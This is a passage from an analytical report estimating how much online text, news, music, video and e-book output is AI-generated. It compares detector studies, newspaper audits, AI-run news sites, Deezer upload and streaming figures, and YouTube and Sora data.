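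These sites were more likely than others to sell goods and services, and less likely to be personal. They also did less to bring visitors back, for example through subscriptions, and seemed to earn money from one-off visits. This fits the break-even rule for very cheap pages.

These shares do not show whether people are writing less, because AI's share can rise by the same amount whether AI text adds to human writing (dilution) or replaces it (displacement). Counting the human-made pages in each crawl would not show this either. Common Crawl chooses how many pages to copy and from which sites, and its policy changed over the period, so the number of human-made pages in its archive can fall even if the number on the web does not.

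### The gap between 33% and 10%

For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate an AI share of 32.8% in August 2026, more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier. This is the largest disagreement, and none of the above explains it. Both studies used Open Pangram on existing pages in Common Crawl and included AI-edited text.

Only the higher figure includes a correction for detector error, so an obvious suspicion is that the detector missed many pages in the other study. The formula shows how many it would have had to miss. Bestvater and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so *Sp* is about 0.99. With *q* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.328, the sensitivity would have to be:

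*Se* = (*q* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)) / *p* = (0.10 − 0.672 × 0.01) / 0.328 ≈ 0.28

In other words, Open Pangram would have to miss nearly three-quarters of all pages with AI text. It detected between 66% and 100% of AI text on the English benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used for calibration. Their combined detection rate for fully AI-made English text was 72.5%. At that rate, the correction would raise 10% only to 12.6%.

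The difference must therefore already be present in the raw flags. Working backwards from 32.8%, with a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, the detector must have flagged about 27% of the English-only pages in the larger study. The two methods sections describe several differences that could account for some of this:

- **Pages with little text.** Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which 58% of all captured pages had. Bestvater and colleagues mention no minimum. If the detector never flags the remaining pages, and English pages are typical, 32.8% of the longer pages is only 19% of all pages. He and Govindan found even less usable prose: just 32% of their 50 million recent pages had an English main text of 200 tokens or more.
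- **Menus and footers.** Visokay and colleagues used software that extracts the main text. Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector the whole body text of each page, where menus, footers and lists of links could hide an AI-written paragraph. How much this matters is unclear. Dolezal and colleagues found that surrounding AI text with HTML, the code that lays out a page, did not affect Pangram 3 at all, but code is not the same as menu text.
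- **Two languages on one page.** Visokay and colleagues put pages with English and another language in a separate group, where the AI share was 20.2%. Bestvater and colleagues may have included some of these pages. Combining the two groups would lower 32.8% to about 28%.
- **The cut-off.** Bestvater and colleagues flagged pages that scored at least 0.2, a threshold they chose to match Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues chose theirs from benchmark texts.

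The two set-ups also gave different results for pages from before ChatGPT, where AI use can't explain the difference. One falsely flagged 4.5% of these pages as AI-made, and the other about 1%. The sample with the higher rate included extra pages from heavily linked sites, where false alarms are more common. Weighting each group of sites by its number of pages lowers that rate to about 3%, still roughly three times the other. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how the researchers selected and prepared the text, or from the cut-off they chose.

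Visokay and colleagues estimate that if they had counted every English page and skipped the text extraction, the detector would have flagged 13–19%. That whole range is above the 10% they say it "brackets", and the published methods do not explain the remaining gap of 3 to 9 points. Explaining it would require running both procedures on the same pages. Until then, the AI share of existing English pages could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third, depending partly on whether pages with hardly any text are counted.

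### Weighting pages by links

A page that nobody visits counts as much in these figures as the front page of a newspaper. Weighting pages by PageRank should bring the figures closer to the exposure share. A site has a high PageRank score if many high-scoring sites link to it. The score can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on the site.

Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by PageRank. The top tier has only about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times. The tail contains 90% of all sites, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. In the text, the researchers give the AI share for three tiers and report that it rises steadily from the top to the tail. The values marked with an asterisk assume equal steps in between.

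| Tier | Share of pages | Share of PageRank | AI share, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Upper-middle | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Middle | 9.4% | 11.2% | 16.8%* |
| Lower-middle | 15.0% | 11.8% | 20.4%* |
| Bottom | 28.3% | 15.4% | 23.9%* |
| Tail | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

Weighting these values by pages gives an average of 23.0%, close to the study's own 23.6%, so the assumed steps are reasonable. Weighting them by PageRank gives 18.7%. This average would stay between 15.8% and 21.3% for any values of the three missing tiers from 13.2% to 27.5%. If PageRank measured attention, the relative exposure weight would be about 0.77, meaning that an AI-made or AI-edited page would get roughly three-quarters of the attention of a human-made one.

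But PageRank is only a rough measure of readership. It is based on links, which website builders often add for reasons unrelated to reading, such as crediting the software they used. Readers arrive through search engines, apps and bookmarks, and they don't click at random. Each site also gets a single score, so its popular pages count the same as its rarely read ones. And Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login or inside an app, which excludes much of social media. The real weight could be much higher or lower than 0.77.

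The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, but more than one page in ten on the most heavily linked sites now contains AI-made or AI-edited text. Institutional sites have changed least. The share is about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses, compared with 29.5% on .com. Bestvater and colleagues find the same ordering but lower shares in 2026, about 1% on .edu and .gov and 9% on .com.

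### How the text differs

Dolezal and colleagues turned six common complaints about what AI-made text does to the web into statements and asked American adults whether they agreed, getting about 300 answers to each. They then looked for a measurable sign of each complaint in their monthly samples of new sites and tested whether it rose or fell with the AI share.

| As AI text spreads… | Public agreement | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share | *p*-value |
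|---|---|---|---|---|
| ideas and viewpoints become less diverse | 60.9% | similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| false information becomes more common | 75.1% | share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72.0% | share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| articles stop linking to sources | 69.9% | links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
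| texts get longer but contain less | 60.7% | how far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| individual styles disappear | 83.0% | overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

(The published answers on false information add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship. For two of the six complaints, that pages became more alike in content and more positive in tone, the *p*-value was below the usual threshold of 0.05. Both values were also below the stricter threshold of about 0.008, which allows for running six tests. The public was most convinced that individual styles were disappearing, but the data did not confirm this.

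However, a correlation across 33 months is weak evidence of cause. The AI share rose over most of the period, so it will correlate with anything else that rose. If the Internet Archive had saved more online shops each year, for example, the average tone would have become more cheerful even without AI.

Pages that the detector classed as AI-made or AI-assisted had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest. If AI-made pages are more often sales pages, as He and Govindan found for whole sites, some of that gap comes from their subject matter. AI pages were also 33% more similar to each other than human pages were, but two randomly chosen AI pages still had very little in common. The similarity scores were 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

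The four failed tests do not show that the public is wrong. With only 33 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to pass the threshold. For individual style, the data are compatible with anything from a slightly negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one of about 0.54. The style measure was also crude, since most English texts share the same common letter sequences. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted specific writing habits on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. This suggests some convergence in style, at least in habits that models are known for.

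The test of factual accuracy used the least data. A model extracted up to five claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online checked them against reliable sources. Each person checked five pages, and some pages went to more than one person, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight per month. With so few pages, the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors.

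The survey and the measurements also cover different material. The survey's statement about false information was about what people were encountering themselves, while the researchers sampled new sites regardless of how many people visited them. Someone who sees more falsehoods in a social media feed than three years ago could be right even if the average new website is as accurate as ever.

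## AI-made news in newspapers, broadcasting and news sites

Estimates of AI-made content across the whole web mix journalism with online shops, company pages and hobby blogs. News should be counted separately because it depends on reporting, such as attending council meetings and phoning witnesses, and that work stops if nobody pays for it.

The largest count, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, covers 1,528 newspapers. The researchers started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working RSS feed, a file that lists a site's newest articles for software to read. About twice a week between mid-June and mid-September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper. Pangram's detector labelled 5.2% of the 186,507 articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI-made passages.

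| Articles, summer 2025 | AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | 0.7% |
| Opinion in the same three papers | 4.6% |

The typical small paper uses less AI than the table suggests. Half of the 750 smaller papers had an AI share below 3%, but some had very high shares, which raised the average to 8.5%. The 24 large papers averaged 5.0%. This difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another that gives less weight to a few extreme papers. Heavy use is concentrated in certain ownership groups. The AI share was above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post. Articles in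 the papers with the largest circulations contained the least AI text, so the exposure share for newspapers is probably below 9%. However, the circulation figures cover only print and mostly date from 2019.

At the three national papers, the detector flagged 0.1% of opinion pieces in 2022 and 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, it flagged opinion pieces 6.4 times as often as news articles. Staff columnists hardly used AI. Most of the flagged writers were infrequent contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. A senator who drafts an op-ed with a chatbot is not replacing a reporter, though the chatbot may be doing a speechwriter's work.

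Spanish-language articles account for about 80% of the AI use outside English. It seems unlikely that the 31% rate arose because papers ran human-written English stories through translation software and the detector mistook the result for AI writing. When the researchers had a model translate 300 articles into 12 languages, translation was far more likely to remove a flag than to add one. In Spanish, 32 of the 200 articles with AI text lost their flag, and only 4 of the 100 human-written articles gained one. However, the test used only one translation model.

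Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* notes that some of the researchers work for Pangram. The company gains if people believe that AI text is common and that its detector is reliable. The study cites a false-alarm rate on news of 0.001%, which comes from Pangram's own tests, but it also cites an outside estimate of 0.08%, which would mean fewer than 150 false alarms among some 17,000 flagged articles. The disagreement with GPTZero described earlier matters more, because if GPTZero was right every time it judged an article flagged as AI-generated to be human, the AI-generated share would fall from 5.2% to about 4.1%.

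### Disclosure and factual errors

The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different paper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Twelve of the papers had public policies allowing AI and two had public policies banning it, while the researchers found no public policy at the other 186. The abstract of the version published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, reports a smaller check that found five disclosures in 100 articles. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, gives an example of a brief but informative disclosure. A weather story on the Pennsylvania site PennLive ended with a note that AI had produced the first draft and staff had reviewed and edited it.

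The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. An article in The Advocate-Messenger about the newspaper's history said it prints five days a week, when it prints twice a week. In a Suncoast News report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations do not match the transcript.

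A gap of 41 to 5 is too large to be chance, but AI may not explain all of it. AI use is concentrated in particular newspapers, which may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Comparing AI-made and human-written articles from the same newspaper would separate the two effects.

### How AI enters a newsroom

Weather forecasts, match reports and company results are the easiest stories to automate because the facts arrive as data and the wording hardly changes from day to day. Weather had the highest AI rate of any topic in the audit, at 27.7%, and the rate was 81% at papers owned by Advance Publications. At CherryRoad Media, 38% of sports stories contained AI text. Automating the forecast frees time if a reporter used to type it up, and little reporting is lost because the information comes from a weather service either way.

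But weather stories made up less than 1% of all the articles, so they account for only about 2% of the AI use. Boone Newsmedia's papers had AI text in 68% of their science and technology stories and 56% of their lifestyle stories, which rarely start from a table of data.

Other newsrooms use AI to write up what reporters have found. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes the "AI rewrite desk" that Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, set up in January 2026. Reporters send in their notes, a specialist uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article, and both the specialist and the reporter check the result. The model makes mistakes most often in quotations, but Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that none of these errors had been published. Atassi also said that reporters produce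 as many stories a week as before and have an extra day for reporting in the field. One of them spent the time interviewing farmers in their homes about a proposed land deal in rural Ohio.

That is the editors' own account, and nobody outside the newsroom has measured the time saved. But the same newsroom had earlier adopted AI tools that searched for possible stories and helped with first drafts. These tools found more stories than the editors expected, and reporters spent more time typing than ever. Whether AI frees time for reporting therefore depends partly on whether editors ask for more articles.

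The Cleveland desk also turns press releases and meeting transcripts into stories. These carry a joint byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk", while stories drafted from a reporter's own notes carry only the reporter's name and don't mention AI. The editor, Chris Quinn, compares the chatbot to Excel, which newspapers don't disclose using either. Drafting from a transcript, unlike drafting from notes, can replace reporting, because a reporter in the room can question a councillor afterwards and a model working from the transcript can't. If the paper would never have sent anyone to that meeting, though, the story adds to its coverage.

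AI text also comes from outside the newsroom, in quotations. Of the articles with long quotations that Pangram labelled human-written, 3.4% contained a quotation it labelled AI-made. One was a statement in the Calexico Chronicle about a grant for shade and greenery at schools. The researchers think someone probably gave the reporter the statement already written.

Papers have long reprinted each other's stories and agency copy, and AI models make it easy to reword them. In the audit, 3.1% of articles that matched another article almost exactly had an AI label, compared with 14.3% of those with similar content in different words. This is consistent with papers using AI to rewrite shared stories, although reporters who cover the same event independently can also produce similar articles.

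The clearest cases of AI extending reporting are in research for stories. The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* reports that the Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology. The Minnesota Star Tribune used ChatGPT to translate an attacker's diary written in mock Cyrillic and had language experts check the translation. In both cases journalists still decided what the material meant and wrote the story. According to CJR, Axios' co-founder Jim VandeHei hopes for a similar gain at its local newsletters, which have one to four journalists each. He wants to automate routine tasks so that the journalists can do more reporting.

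Some evidence suggests that the time AI saves does not go into reporting. The newspaper researchers also examined 20,132 articles by ten reporters, nearly all veterans. The share containing AI text rose from zero before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, and to 90% for one reporter. None of the ten disclosed using AI. In pairs of excerpts from three of these reporters, the AI-flagged text was vaguer and had fewer specific names, places and dates than the same reporter's human-written work. If AI had freed time for reporting, one would expect more such detail. But the researchers picked the excerpts by hand, and they chose the ten reporters because the detector had already flagged several of their articles, so other reporters may differ.

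### News sites run almost wholly by AI

Some news sites have no reporters. In early 2024 the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began to get Google alerts for news sites he had never heard of, whose listed journalists did not exist. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that their articles were software translations into French from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or AI paraphrases of stories by real reporters. Manach has now identified more than 15,000 such sites in French. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them, so many must own dozens each.

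Most of these sites earn their money from programmatic advertising. When a reader opens a page, advertisers' software bids for the ad space on an exchange in a fraction of a second. The bids depend mainly on who the reader seems to be, so a well-known company can pay a site that its staff have never seen. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 141 major brands advertising on AI-run sites within two months. In October 2025 one such site, News 24, falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl, which it did not sponsor. The page carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies.

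Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly ad requests to low-quality AI-made pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. One page view can trigger several requests, and bots trigger them too, so there are far fewer human readers than requests, and their number may not have grown at the same rate.

Readers rarely go directly to a site they have never heard of, so operators depend on search engines, Google Discover (which suggests articles to people who have not searched for anything) and, increasingly, chatbots. The "GEO" in Flynn and Fischer's title stands for generative engine optimisation, or writing pages so that AI search tools will use and cite them.

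An operator can also gain an audience by buying existing publications. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling ones, including VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily, and filled them with AI-made articles under the names of invented experts. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered* that the articles often took the top places in Google News' personalised feed, with many slight variations on the same story. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. The company stopped publishing in September 2026, after the reporters' magazine, Futurism, exposed it.

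NewsGuard's latest count, reported in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, was 3,006 AI-run sites in 16 languages in March 2026. Pangram's detector picks out sites with a substantial amount of AI-made text, and NewsGuard's analysts then check them and remove false alarms. NewsGuard lists a site only if it also looks like the work of human journalists, does not clearly disclose its use of AI, and shows strong evidence that nobody is editing the output properly, such as chatbot error messages left in articles. NewsGuard links 358 of the sites, about one in eight, to a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers, so not all of them exist to earn advertising money.

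NewsGuard's count is a poor guide to growth. It listed 49 sites in April 2023 and 1,121 in November 2024, but it found the original 49 by searching for phrases that chatbots tend to produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. Better detection would raise the count even if the real number of sites stayed the same. NewsGuard puts current growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month, which over a year would add more sites than the whole list contains, so the rapid pace must be recent. Some of it may come from the new detection system. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells the list to advertisers. Even so, Manach's count for French alone is five times as high, which suggests NewsGuard's list is far from complete, although the two may define an AI site differently.

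A site can be open about its use of AI and still depend on human reporters. The Dissent, which covered San Francisco, presented itself as an AI newsroom with seven AI "reporters", each with a name, a beat and a biography. Its founder, Dakota Carrasco, who works in finance, ran it alone, spending 10 to 15 hours a week on it. The software searched news sites, Reddit and city records for stories and wrote its own versions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that one of The Dissent's articles closely resembled an investigation its own reporter had published 56 days earlier. The article credited the reporter but did not link to the original.

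The Dissent had 5,787 visits in July 2026, while Mission Local and its main competitors had between several hundred thousand and several million. The Dissent's traffic would earn about $58 a month at the rate of $10 per thousand visits used earlier.

### AI presenters

Broadcasters can use AI to write a script, present it, or both. In the best-known cases, AI supplied the face and voice. China's state news agency Xinhua introduced an AI newsreader in 2018, and Kuwait News later introduced Fedha, which asked viewers in Arabic what kind of news they preferred. Specialists quoted in The New Daily's *Kuwaiti newsreader is just one facet of AI penetration of media* thought Fedha was only presenting the news, and one guessed that a person was checking everything.

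In October 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed an hour-long documentary, *Will AI Take My Job?*, whose presenter, Aisha Gaban, appeared to report from several places. The Express Tribune's *Between reality and illusion* (2025) reports that viewers learned only in the final moments that Gaban did not exist. An AI fashion company had made the presenter for the film's producers, according to the trade publication IBC. Channel 4 said the film followed its guidelines, which commit it to telling audiences when it uses AI. The guidelines evidently allow it to do so at the end of a programme.

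Channel 4 did not adopt AI presenters afterwards. TechRadar's *Channel 4 makes history with Britain’s first AI TV presenter* reports that the channel's head of news, Louisa Compton, called the film a stunt that showed how easily audiences could be fooled, and said the channel would not make a habit of it.

The Garden Island, the only daily paper on Kauai, Hawaii, posted videos on YouTube and Instagram in which two AI-generated newscasters, James and Rose, read out its routine local news. 404 Media's *Historic Newspaper Uses Janky AI Newscasters Instead of Human Journalists* describes their voices as stilted and robotic. The software, from the Israeli startup Caledo, turns written articles into news videos, so somebody still has to report and write the articles. It could put a television presenter out of work, but a small newspaper might otherwise have made no videos.

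Nobody has published a measurement of how much television or radio output is AI-made. The newspaper researchers could download articles as text and run them through a detector, but nobody has done the equivalent for a large sample of broadcasts. A few publicised AI presenters show that the technology works, but not how common it is, especially in scripts, where the audience would notice nothing unusual.

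### New coverage or fewer reporters?

Carrasco argues that AI newsrooms suit places where a newspaper cannot afford to cover everything. AI stories there would dilute human-made news without displacing it, and readers would gain if the stories were accurate. But The Dissent's software ran in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, where it could draw on the work of many reporters. In a town with no newspaper, it would have only press releases, public records and social media. The software did once seem to break a story, about a business closing, by following up a tip on Reddit. But the AI apparently invented the article's claim that the site had asked the owner for comment, according to a San Francisco Standard report cited in *We're already living through journalism's dystopian future* (Schenwar, Owliaei and Jeffery, 2026).

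AI can cover some events without a reporter if they are online. The founder of another AI-run site, RuntimeWire, fed a livestreamed OpenAI presentation into an article generator. Mission Local reports that the site published its account about six minutes after the session, more than three hours before the technology magazine Wired published a human-written one. AI could cover council meetings and court hearings the same way if they have a public video feed, but it could not carry out an investigation that depends on winning a source's trust.

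Brown Brothers Media came closest to directly replacing human writers, by publishing AI-made articles under invented names on sites that had once been reputable. But the sites were already struggling, and some of their writers might have lost their jobs without AI. Sites that paraphrase other publishers' stories can also harm those publishers indirectly, by taking visits from the original story without paying for the reporting. The Dissent cannot have taken many visits, but a network that reaches the top of Google News could. Publishers also lose visits to AI answers in search.

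Nobody has yet measured how many reporting jobs AI has replaced. The newspaper audit gives the AI share for only a single summer, so it cannot show whether AI content replaced human work or was added to it. Finding out would require staff numbers and counts of original stories from before and after papers adopted AI, and the same figures for similar papers that did not adopt it.

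## AI-made music, video and books

A music service records every upload and every play, so it can directly compare how much AI-made music is uploaded with how much is played. The French streaming service Deezer publishes both figures. Nobody has yet made this direct comparison for news.

### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Since January 2025 Deezer has run its own AI detector on incoming music, looking for faint traces that song generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound. It counts only fully AI-generated tracks, so AI-assisted songs count as human-made. The figures below come from Deezer's statements, from Deezer (2025) to *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), except for the April 2025 track count, which comes from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

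| Date | AI-made tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 (peak) | 90,000 | just over 50% | just under 90,000 |

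Growth seems to have paused since then. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer was still receiving nearly 90,000 AI-made tracks a day in October 2026, and they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days.

The other uploads have stayed at around 90,000 a day, while AI-made tracks have roughly doubled the total. AI-made music has therefore diluted human work without visibly displacing it, at least in the number of tracks. But AI-made songs that the detector misses are counted as human-made, which could hide a fall in human output. Deezer, which sells the detector to other companies, says it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. Michigan Public (2025) adds that, by Deezer's own account, the tool recognises songs only from certain generators, so uploaders can get around it.

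AI-made tracks get 1–3% of streams on Deezer. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone generated them to inflate the play count. In September 2025, AI-made tracks got about 0.5% of streams, and up to 70% of those were fraudulent.

### Fraud and the shared royalty pool

Fraud is profitable because most streaming services put the money for musicians into one pool and divide it in proportion to plays. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for a month in which its users play 250 million tracks. Each play earns $0.004, so a band with a million plays gets $4,000. If a fraudster uploads 10,000 AI-made songs and has bots play each one 500 times, that adds 5 million plays. The pool is still $1 million, so each play now earns about $0.0039. The fraudster collects about $19,600, and the band gets about $3,920 for the same million plays.

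Bots can play human-made songs as easily as AI-made ones, but AI can cheaply supply more songs to spread the plays across. Five million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, while 500 plays of each of 10,000 songs might not. If the service removes the false plays before it divides the pool, as Deezer does, the band gets its full $4,000.

Deezer (2026) reports that 8% of streams on its platform in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI-made tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, fraudulent streams of AI-made tracks account for 1.7 of the 8 percentage points, so most fraudulent streams were of other music.

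Deezer concludes that fraud is the main reason people upload AI-made tracks. Its figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they describe plays rather than uploaders. Most AI-made tracks on the service are never played, according to the notes in Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and an unplayed track earns a fraudster nothing. Some of the people uploading these tracks may be hobbyists or hoping for a hit.

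### The exposure weight for music

Rearranging the earlier formula gives the relative exposure weight from the two shares:

*w* = *a*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *a*))

With a supply share of 50% and an exposure share of 2%, AI-made tracks have a weight of about 0.02. If fraudulent plays are excluded, their share of plays would be about 0.3% and their weight about 0.003.

Both numbers understate how a new AI-made song does against a new human-made one. The 50% is a share of the latest uploads, while the 2% is a share of plays across the whole catalogue, which includes decades of music from before song generators existed. New human-made songs also get few plays compared with older hits. If, for illustration, a quarter of all plays went to tracks uploaded since January 2025, AI-made tracks would have 8% of the plays of recent music. According to the table, they were somewhat over a third of uploads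 in that period, so the weight would be about 0.15, which is still low but seven times the first estimate.

Deezer also keeps AI-made tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and it credits this policy for their low share of streams. That share therefore depends on what Deezer shows people as well as what they like, and it could be higher on services that recommend these tracks.

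### AI acts in the charts

A few AI acts have found large audiences. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated singer called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's US chart of country song downloads. The act had 2.3 million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to WDEF's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart*. The chart position is weaker evidence of a large audience, because few people still buy downloads. Green's *Chart Success Without Artists* reports that about 3,000 sales were enough to reach number one.

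Radio play is harder to get. Xania Monet, an AI singer that Telisha Jones of Mississippi created to turn her poems into songs, was the first known AI act to reach a Billboard radio chart. The act peaked at number 30 in adult R&B, according to Tubefilter's *AI performers are making it onto the Billboard charts* (2025). Tangermann's *Billboard Says at Least One AI-Generated “Artist” Is Charting Every Week Now* reports that at least one AI or AI-assisted act charted in each of four consecutive weeks in autumn 2025.

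In 2026 AI songs moved from these specialist charts to the main ones. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands as Major Labels, Streaming Platforms, and Legal Firms* (2026) reports that one topped the Swedish Top 50 and drew over five million Spotify streams in a few weeks. In the United States, "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, entered the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that an executive at the company Treblo then appeared to confirm that the song was AI-generated. If so, it would be the first AI-generated hit on that chart. Fenix Flexin already had fans from the group Shoreline Mafia. Most of the 90,000 daily uploads presumably lack a human contribution like his existing following or Xania Monet's lyrics.

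Even with hits like these, AI-made music could account for only a few per cent of what people hear, because a handful of songs can reach millions of people while almost all the rest go unheard. The earnings are small for an industry of this size. The video-editing company Kapwing estimated that the ten biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million from Spotify and YouTube (Paste, *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million*, 2026). Charts may also become a poorer guide to what people hear. Australia's recording industry association has decided to remove AI-generated tracks from its charts, while streaming services still carry them (Barnett, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*, 2026).

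### Short videos on YouTube

Outsiders can't count YouTube's uploads and views as Deezer counts its own, so Kapwing examined what the ranking algorithm shows a new user. In October 2025 its researchers opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 Shorts (vertical clips that play one after another) in the feed. They judged 104 of them, or 21%, to be AI-generated and 165, or 33%, to be "brainrot", which PPC Land describes as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video. *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* makes clear that the two categories overlap, so adding the figures would count many videos twice.

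This measures exposure, so it is more useful here than a count of uploads, but it rests on one account and one run of 500 videos. A feed adjusts to what the user watches, so the videos were not independent draws, and another account might have seen far more or far fewer AI-made ones. Regular users' feeds could also differ in either direction, because those users have a viewing history that a new account lacks. The researchers classified the videos by eye, so they would have missed convincing AI footage. Some reports describe the 104 as AI "slop", meaning careless mass-produced content, which would leave out any AI-made video of better quality. Kapwing sells AI-powered editing tools.

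The second part of the study covered about 15,000 channels, the 100 most popular in each country. Kapwing found that 278 of them, under 2%, published only AI slop. Together these channels had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated their income at $117 million a year, according to PrimeTimer. That averages about $420,000 a channel, although the top ten take more than a quarter of the total. The figures show that AI slop can attract viewers, but its share of viewing can't be calculated without total views for the other channels.

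The journalist Max Read found that most producers of AI-made videos live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where a successful channel can pay more than the median wage, according to The Decoder. Low wages help to explain this, because a video that earns too little to be worth making in London can still be worth making in Nairobi.

### Feeds with only AI-made video

In autumn 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of only AI-made video. Meta put its feed, Vibes, inside the Meta AI app. OpenAI built a separate app, Sora, where users generated short clips, added themselves to scenes and remixed each other's work.

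OpenAI's Sora app passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 it had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* reports that monthly downloads fell from a peak of about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, and that purchases over the app's lifetime came to only $2.1 million. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app (AP, 2026). It set 26 April as the last day for users and 24 September for developers who had built the model into their products, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

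Cost, as well as audience interest, contributed to Sora's closure. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power, which OpenAI wanted for business products. Unlike an extra article, an extra video still costs enough to generate that a free app with millions of users can lose a lot of money. Downloads also count new users, so they can fall while existing users watch as much as before.

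Sora's decline is consistent with the success of AI channels on YouTube. People had to choose to spend time on Sora, while YouTube viewers see AI-made Shorts mixed in with other videos and only have to keep watching.

### Film and television

In the best-known cases from film and television, AI did one part of a human production. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors in July 2025 that the Argentine series *El Eternauta* included a collapsing building made with generative AI. He said that the sequence took a tenth of the time conventional effects would have taken, and that the show could not have afforded them. By his account, AI added a scene without taking work from effects artists, although a production with more money might have hired them. The editor of *The Brutalist* (2024), Dávid Jancsó, described using voice software to correct the lead actors' Hungarian pronunciation.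 Both cases count as AI-assisted content in this report.

Disney had planned to stream selected fan-made Sora videos of its characters on Disney+. Its deal with OpenAI collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora, according to VentureBeat. No one has published a count of how much film and television is AI-made.

### E-books on Amazon

Books offer better evidence on established creators, because researchers can follow the same authors for years. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books on Amazon by searching its site for each category and month from 2020 to 2025. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. New travel titles per month rose ninefold. According to FlowingData, Amazon said its internal figures did not show that much growth, but it would not share them.

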